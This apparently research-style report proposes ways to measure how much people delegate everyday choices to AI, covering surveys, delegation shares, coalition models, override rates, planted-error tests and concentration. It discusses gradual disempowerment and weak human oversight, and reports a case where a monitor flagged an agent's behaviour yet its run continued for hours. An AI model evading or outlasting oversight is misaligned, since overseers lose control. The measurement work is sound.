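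The method also needs many participants. If 500 people get five prompts a day for a week, researchers send 17,500 prompts. If people answer 70% of them, are making a choice at 20% of the prompts they answer, and use AI for 2% of those choices, only 49 answers concern AI. Insurance that renews automatically would not appear at all, because there is no moment when the person is deciding. People also can't report an algorithm they haven't noticed, even if researchers ask right away.

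### What national surveys ask about AI

National surveys mostly measure whether people use AI, how much they think it influences them, whether they feel dependent on it, or what they would let it do. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes an Elon University poll that covers the first three in one sample of American adults. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) has a much larger survey of people in Britain, who were selected through randomly chosen addresses and could answer on paper.

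Several companies have also published surveys. City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* covers one by EY (2026), a consultancy that advises businesses on AI. Ipsos, a polling company, collects its results in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Verian and YouGov have polled people in Britain. Cawley's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* (October 2026) covers a poll by the research company Censuswide, and InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) gives the poll's main figures.

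| What people reported | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: a language model in the past week | 65% | 1,505 US adults, May 2026 | Rainie and Anderson |
| Use: generative AI in the past three months | 59% | 30,698 people aged 16 or over in the UK, November 2025 to March 2026 | DSIT |
| Use: AI in the past six months, including for route planning | 74% | UK consumers | City AM |
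| Influence: AI already heavily influences their daily routine | 18% | The same 1,505 US adults | Rainie and Anderson |
| Influence: AI products and services have profoundly changed their daily lives | 54% | Adults in 32 countries | Ipsos |
| Dependence: they are growing too dependent on language models | 39% | 1,163 US users of language models | Rainie and Anderson |
| Dependence: they worry about people becoming dependent on AI | 71% | UK adults | Verian |
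| Willingness: they would give an AI agent no control over their lives | 34% | 2,000 UK adults | InternetUA |
| Willingness: they would not trust AI to act for them without approval | 72% | UK adults, December 2025 | YouGov |

The figures for use don't show which country uses AI more, because they differ in definitions, dates, sampling methods and the length of time covered. The British figure is lower than the American one even though it covers three months rather than a single week, which would be expected to catch more users. EY's figure is higher partly because it includes route planning and customer support, where people may use AI without opening a chatbot.

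Elon's figure for weekly use was 52% in early 2025, so it rose by 13 percentage points in little more than a year. The two figures are comparable only if both polls used the same question and similar samples. The rise is compatible with King's College London's finding that over 40% of people are limiting their AI use, since someone who cuts back from daily use to twice a week is still a weekly user.

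Rainie and Anderson also report in their summary that 63% of Americans feel that AI heavily influences their daily routine or expect it to. That total combines the 18% of adults who already feel this influence with another 45% who don't yet but expect to within the next five years. The 18% can't be compared with Ipsos' 54%, which comes from 32 countries and concerns changes over the past three to five years.

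The 39% who feel too dependent are a share of users, not of all adults. If weekly users resemble the other users in the sample, people who feel too dependent make up about a quarter of adults (0.39 × 0.65). Feeling dependent is also weak evidence of heavy use. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between logged use and people's answers to questions about problematic use. Elon's poll also found that 39% of users said AI had improved their decision-making, while only 6% said AI had made it worse. Verian's 71% measures something different, because people can worry about others becoming dependent without feeling dependent themselves.

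Elon's question about following AI's recommendations comes closest to measuring reliance. Among users, 73% said they follow them always, most of the time or sometimes, but "sometimes" could mean one time in ten. And 66% of users said they check AI's accuracy against other sources. At least 39% of users must be in both groups, so many who follow AI's recommendations also check at least some of its answers.

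### How wording changes willingness

The headline from the Censuswide poll was that 84% of Britons would not give AI agents significant control over their lives. That figure combines the 34% who would give them no control with the 50% who would give them a low or moderate amount, so the headline could also have been that half of Britons would give agents limited control. The most popular arrangement, chosen by 27%, was for AI to prepare an action and wait for approval. InternetUA's article on the poll names no sponsor, though it quotes a partner at the law firm Punter Southall on who is liable for what an AI does.

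A survey by Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, gives a very different impression. Hale (2026) reports in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* that 74% of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten trust agents to complete purchases without their approval. The second result is more informative because it concerns a specific action. The share still depends on which action people have in mind, as in the financial poll reported by Ingham.

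### Questions worth repeating every year

A yearly survey should keep Elon's question about use in the past week, because a week is short enough to remember and the answer doesn't depend on what people mean by "often". Ipsos found that the share of Americans who say they use AI tools "often" rose from 17% to 24% in under a year, but people's idea of "often" may change as AI becomes more common. The questions about influence and dependence are also worth repeating, though they measure how people feel rather than how many decisions they hand over.

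To measure delegation, pollsters could ask people about the last time they made a particular kind of choice. For example, they could ask people who recently booked a restaurant whether they had one in mind before they opened an app or asked an AI, and whether they compared its suggestion with anything else. They could also ask whether an AI agent had bought or booked anything for them in the past month without their approval of that particular purchase or booking. This would measure what people do, whereas most of the questions about agents measure only what people are willing to let them do.

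DSIT's survey would suit these questions because it is annual and large. If 1% of people had let an agent buy something without approval, a sample of 30,698 would include about 300 of them, compared with about 15 in a sample the size of Elon's. But only about a fifth of the adults at the sampled addresses responded, and they may differ from those who didn't.

Pollsters will sometimes have to change a question, for instance when people stop using the term "language model". DSIT warns against comparing its results on internet use and digital skills with those of an earlier government survey, because the questions and methods changed. To keep results comparable, pollsters can spend one year asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one. The difference between the halves' answers shows how much of any apparent change comes from the wording.

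## Which metrics could track a growing share of choices made by AI?

A yearly survey could show whether people hand over more choices to AI than the year before. One reason to track this is the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small handovers, without any AI seizing power.

### Why people want such a number

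Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and officials, so both have to give people some of what they want. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary. If AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Each handover may be sensible on its own, and a firm that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example if companies that profit from AI lobby against limits on it.

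Ordinary purchases matter to this argument because consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Kulveit and colleagues think algorithms have taken over only a small share of economic choices so far. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of widely consumed content made by people rather than AI. A rise in delegated choices wouldn't prove that the possible future they describe had begun, because people could let software choose all their dinners and still vote, earn a living and control their savings.

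*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, for example, they might be building more of what they want. Boudreaux, who helped develop a model of lost human influence at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI has increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations. He still sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, since he expects to accept whatever it gives him.

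Deferring to AI isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults sometimes choose to give up authority, which doesn't by itself disempower them. Suppose two tenants each ask a chatbot about a lease. One would otherwise have signed it unread and now understands it, while the other used to read leases carefully and no longer does. Their usage records could be identical, so adoption figures can't show whether people are gaining or losing control. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell the two apart among their open research questions.

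### Four measures from online retail

Breunig's *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* borrows four measures from the history of online shopping. Applied to AI, adoption is how many people use it, frequency is how often they use it, assortment is the kinds of task they use it for, and share is the percentage of all their tasks they use it for.

Different metrics can give very different impressions of the same change. Breunig reports that 22% of Americans had bought something online by 2000 and that 79% were buying online by 2016, but only 15% were doing so at least weekly. Frequency can also rise while share stays the same. Someone who eats out four times a month and asks AI about one of the meals has a share of 25%. If they later eat out eight times a month and ask about two, the frequency has doubled but the share is still 25%. Breunig would read this as new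 activity rather than AI replacing an old habit.

AI's share of all decisions can't be calculated the way retailers calculate the online share of sales, because nobody knows the total number of decisions. Share can be measured only for kinds of choices that leave a record, such as restaurant bookings. None of the four measures shows whether people check what the AI gives them, so Breunig adds a fifth, "posture", which ranges from avoiding AI for a task to supervising it to delegating fully.

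Breunig recommends watching what experts delegate, since novices may delegate simply because they can't supervise. This suits his purpose, which is partly to judge what AI can do. Someone tracking human influence over everyday choices would also need to include novices, who are the least able to notice a bad recommendation.

### Which groups can settle a decision

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models decisions that people make together. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree, and a minimal coalition is a decisive one that would lose this power if any member left.

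Three proposed metrics could track AI's share of choices: how decisive coalitions (groups that can settle a choice) are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat sit on a committee that decides by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a choice, as can all three together, so there are four decisive coalitions. The three pairs are minimal because neither member of a pair can settle a choice alone. The table shows what happens if AIs take over some of the seats.

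| Members | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions without a human | Places in them held by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cat | Ann + Ben, Ann + Cat, Ben + Cat | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Ann, Ben, one AI | Ann + Ben, Ann + AI, Ben + AI | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Ann, two AIs | Ann + AI 1, Ann + AI 2, AI 1 + AI 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

The minimal coalition has two members in every row, so its size alone doesn't show the change. Its composition does, because in the last row the two AIs can outvote Ann. If they are copies of one model and always agree, Ann never affects the result, even though the committee's rules give her as much power as either AI. Detecting this requires voting records as well as the rules.

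Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That condition isn't alarming in itself. If Ann, Ben and Cat all had to agree on every choice, the three of them would form the only minimal coalition, and all would be human. The number of coalitions is therefore informative only if we also know who belongs to them.

People can also lose influence while keeping all the votes. Moon and Boudreaux call one way this happens "agenda control", in which AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. If software cuts 50 possible venues to two and three humans then vote, every coalition is still human, but the voters never considered the other 48 venues. Recommendation systems similarly narrow the options for a viewer choosing a film. An auditor would need the list of rejected options to detect this.

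The coalition metrics suit company boards and public bodies better than private life, where one person usually decides. When a shopping agent needs its owner's approval, neither can complete the purchase alone, so the minimal coalition contains both, whether the owner studies the proposal or taps "yes" without reading it.

### Amplification or delegation

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) tries to separate AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that replaces them. Its metrics compare the person's score alone, the AI's score alone, and their score together. Suppose the person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the AI answers 80, and together they answer 84, four more than the AI alone. If the person answers only 54 alone two years later, their unaided score has fallen by six.

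- Cognitive Amplification Index = (joint score − better single score) / better single score = (84 − 80) / 80 = 0.05.
- Dependency Ratio = AI score / joint score = 80 / 84 = 0.95.
- Human Reliance Index = 1 − Dependency Ratio = 0.05.
- Human Cognitive Drift Rate = change in the person's unaided score / time = (54 − 60) / 2 = −3 points a year.

The person and the AI together do slightly better than the AI alone, but the person is getting worse. Di Santi and Florida call this combination of good joint results, heavy AI dominance and declining human skill the "automation trap".

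The Dependency Ratio, which divides the AI's score alone by the joint score, doesn't measure dependence well. If a person and an AI would each score 80 alone, and the person never opens the AI, the joint score is 80 and the ratio is 1, at the top of the range labelled "AI-dominated". The ratio can also exceed 1 if the pair does worse than the AI would have done alone. If they score 72, for example, it is 80 / 72, or 1.11. The Human Reliance Index has the same faults because it is calculated from the ratio.

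The drift rate is more useful, although it needs a comparison group, like any other test for lost skills. So far, Di Santi and Florida have tested the metrics only in a computer simulation, and its results mostly follow from its assumptions. No pair beat the better of its two members until Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill contribute to the joint result.

### What agents could take over

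Another approach is to estimate how much people could delegate. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two of Anthropic's AI models to rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks from a US government database. A task counted as partly delegable if an agent could complete substantial steps but a person still had to do or check something essential, and as fully delegable if the person only had to assign it and accept the result. The paper weights these ratings by employment in 146 countries and estimates that 35.2% of working time goes to tasks that are at least partly delegable, and 2.5% to fully delegable tasks.

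The larger figure counts all the time spent on a task, even if an agent could do only some of it. Counting only the time agents could take over gives 29.5%. The result also depends heavily on which model rates the tasks. Using one model's ratings alone gives 35.3%, and using the other's gives 51.4%. When the researchers told the first model it was a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it rated as at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8% in a sample of 1,500.

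Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call their index an upper bound, because an employer may not use an agent even where one could do the job. But the estimate may be too low, since human raters judged 45.7% of 300 tasks to be at least partly delegable, compared with 36.7% for the models' combined rating. People can also delegate tasks that AI does badly, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they accepted wrong answers to puzzles, so the index is an upper bound only on what people can delegate successfully.

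It also covers only paid work, so it leaves out choices like which film to watch or which route to take home. Someone could build a similar index from a list of household choices, but would have to keep the same rating model and instructions every year. Otherwise, more generous ratings could be mistaken for more capable agents.

### A delegation share for one domain

Some questionnaires for companies include a direct question about how many decisions AI makes. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) has one, with answers ranging from no AI involvement to more than 55% of recurring decisions fully automated. A middle answer is that AI recommends 10–30% of decisions and a human must approve them. No answer fits a company where AI recommends 80% of decisions and a human approves each one, because the scale combines how many decisions involve AI with how fully people delegate them.

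A delegation share can keep the two apart:

delegation share = sum of (weight × degree handed over) / sum of weights

The weight is how much a decision counts. The degree runs from 0, if the person chose alone, to 1, if the system settled the choice. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar scale for organisations. If an AI recommends ordering 200 units and a trusted older method recommends 100, a degree of 0.5 means ordering 150. Most everyday choices, such as which of two laptops to buy, can't be split this way, so they need a rule for assigning the degree.

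For online shopping, a purchase could score 1 if an assistant picked the product and the buyer accepted it without checking, 0.5 if the buyer compared the assistant's pick with something else before accepting it, and 0 if the buyer chose without the assistant. This rule ignores the shop's own search ranking, which a broader measure would include. The table applies the rule to ten invented purchases. The stakes are what a bad choice would cost the buyer, in dollars.

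| Purchase | Degree handed over | Stakes | Stakes × degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Batteries | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Detergent | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Phone charger | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Novel | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| T-shirt | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Running shoes | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Birthday present | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Washing machine | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Laptop | 0 | 1,150 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 2,000 | 120 |

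With equal weights, the delegation share is 5.5 / 10, or 55%. Weighted by stakes, it is 120 / 2,000, or 6%. These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of how people shop, but they show that the same month can look like heavy delegation or very little, depending on the weights.

If the assistant had also picked the laptop, the equal-weight share would rise from 55% to 65%, and the stakes-weighted share from 6% to 63.5%. A single expensive purchase can dominate one person's weighted figure, though averaging over thousands of people would smooth this out. The value given to a checked choice matters less here. Counting the three checked purchases as 0, which fits a strict definition of delegation, gives 40% with equal weights and 2.5% when weighted by stakes.

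Publishing both versions would make it harder for researchers to pick whichever looks better. They should also fix the weights before they see the data. Price is a convenient but sometimes bad measure of stakes, since a $10 medicine can do more harm than a $1,000 television. Asking buyers how much a bad choice would matter to them would cover such cases, but the answers would be less consistent.

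A metric also needs to define what counts as one decision, particularly for agents that work in many small steps. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that measures based only on volume exaggerate AI's role. In their example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents to resolve a famous mathematical problem, and the agents produced text that would take one person thousands of years to read. If every step a shopping agent took counted as a decision, the human share of decisions would fall towards zero even for people who approved every purchase.

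To assign the degree, researchers need to know what the buyer checked. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording which parts of a task a person hands over, how they inspect the result, and when they take back control, but haven't yet tried this. Their survey of students suggests why one measurement isn't enough: the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task (confidence interval 2% to 45%), even after adjusting for trust. However, some participants saw the videos in a fixed order, so the later tasks may just have suited the AI better.

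Even a carefully measured share doesn't show whether the buyer would have picked the same toothpaste without the assistant.

### What to report beside the share

Five other measures would help show whether a given delegation share is a problem. Their costs differ widely, mainly because companies already record some of the data, while other data require new tests.

| Measure | Who holds the data | Main cost |
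|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The company that runs the system | Low if it already logs suggestions and final choices |
| Detection of planted errors | Nobody, until someone runs a test | Writing realistic errors and paying people to review them |
| Performance without the tool | Mostly nobody, apart from some workplaces | Testing the same people for years, with a comparison group |
| Ease of reversal | Companies, for refunds and cancellations | Paying testers to try to undo or stop each service |
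| Concentration | Each company, for its own users only | Combining the records of competitors |

**Override rate.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often people override a machine with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing it. If an assistant proposes 1,000 purchases, an audit finds that 80 were bad, and buyers overrode 20, then at least 60 bad purchases went through. RAND also suggests tracking the override rate over time, but a falling rate may only mean that the AI has improved. A company could also lower the rate by hiding the button for changing an order, or raise it by adding suggestions that everyone rejects.

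The time people take to approve a proposal is some further evidence. Approving a laptop after two seconds suggests that the buyer didn't compare it with anything, unless they had done so earlier. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the buyer may have been doing something else.

**Planted errors.** A reviewer who approves everything can look the same in the records as one who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements in which the reviewer can't exercise independent judgment "fictional human oversight". Testers can expose this by inserting mistakes and counting how many the reviewer catches. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the testers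 already know. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests that organisations using automated decisions consider "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

For everyday choices, a test shop could plant errors by having an assistant recommend a printer that exceeds the buyer's stated budget or doesn't work with their computer. The shop should be simulated or cancel the order before anyone pays. Planting errors in real medical advice would be dangerous.

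Such a test has to hide the planted errors among many ordinary recommendations. Estimating the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, participants have to review 2,000, which takes about 33 hours in total at a minute each. That is manageable for one product, but testing hundreds would take thousands of hours.

The result depends on which errors the testers plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that no system found were all pieces of information Litvak had deleted. The study didn't test people, but shoppers may also find omissions hard to notice, and leaving out the best product is one of the likelier ways for an assistant to mislead them.

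Litvak didn't count false alarms. A person who rejects every recommendation catches every planted error, so testers should also report how many sound recommendations people reject. Pistillo and colleagues add that these tests probably overstate detection in real life, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. A company could improve its score by planting obvious mistakes or warning reviewers beforehand.

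An error can also continue after it is caught. According to a comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, organisations may respond slowly to a problem they have correctly identified, or avoid responding for fear of liability. In an OpenAI incident described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

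**Performance without the tool.** Di Santi and Florida's drift rate is one metric of this kind. Results could look too good if people practise before a scheduled test or a company chooses skills that rarely decline. For matters of taste, testers could check related skills, such as whether someone can still find the cheapest flight that meets their own requirements. These tests would take years to show a trend, but they need to start early because nobody can later measure how well people did before they used AI.

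**Ease of reversal** covers both undoing one choice and taking back the whole task. Testers could measure how many minutes it takes to return a product an agent bought, and what share of people manage to switch off automatic buying. A company could do well on both measures even if its customers couldn't manage without it. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux says people might lack the skills to take back control, and that removing AI from many decisions at once could be very costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to check whether they still have the expertise and procedures to restore human decision-making. Switching the AI off for a day occasionally would test this more convincingly than a written plan.

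**Concentration.** *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models and companies may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Two countries could delegate the same share of choices, but if everyone in one country used the same system, a single flaw or update would affect everyone there. The sum of squared shares, which was used to measure how concentrated Netflix viewing was, can also measure this difference if it is calculated from each system's share of delegated choices. It equals 1 when a single system makes all of them.

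Counting brands can make the market look more varied than it is. Five shopping apps with equal shares give a concentration score of 0.2, but if four of them run on the same model, the score by model is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Companies may prefer not to disclose whose model they use. Separate models can also share biases, as Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents did in favouring the top row, so even a low score wouldn't guarantee varied choices.

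### What could start now

Online purchases and restaurant bookings are good places to begin, because receipts and reservations supply a total. A small set of measures would be enough for a first attempt:

| Measure | How to begin | Records it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation share, with equal weights and by stakes | Volunteers share their receipts and answer short questions about recent purchases | Receipts, and the assistant's record of what it proposed and what the buyer checked |
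| Purchases and bookings without approval | Companies report the number and total value each quarter | Agents' logs, including who approved the final step |
| Override rate beside error rate | Independent reviewers judge a random sample of proposals | Proposals, final choices and refunds |
| Planted errors caught | The same volunteers use a simulated shop once a year | None from companies, unless the test uses their own product |
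| Concentration by underlying model | A regulator combines companies' figures | Number of delegated purchases, with the model and version used |

A panel of 2,000 people who each make ten online purchases a month would supply 20,000 purchases. If they delegated 2% of these to AI, researchers would have 400 cases to study each month. People willing to share their receipts may be more willing to use AI, so researchers would need to check the panel's results against a random survey.

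The panel could also follow one person across several companies, which no company can do from its own logs. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't see whether someone returned with the same kind of decision every day. Researchers could link consenting participants' chats, purchases and returns, and publish only totals.

Companies are unlikely to supply comparable records unless someone sets a standard. Pistillo and colleagues found that leading AI companies disclose only voluntarily and sporadically how much of their own research they hand to AI agents, and that each uses its own metrics. The published version of the most extensive outside assessment so far omitted most of the decisive evidence, and one planned check was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a government standard and independent examination of what companies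 report. For shopping agents, the examiners would need the right to draw their own random sample of transactions, because a company that chose the sample could leave out purchases that customers never checked.
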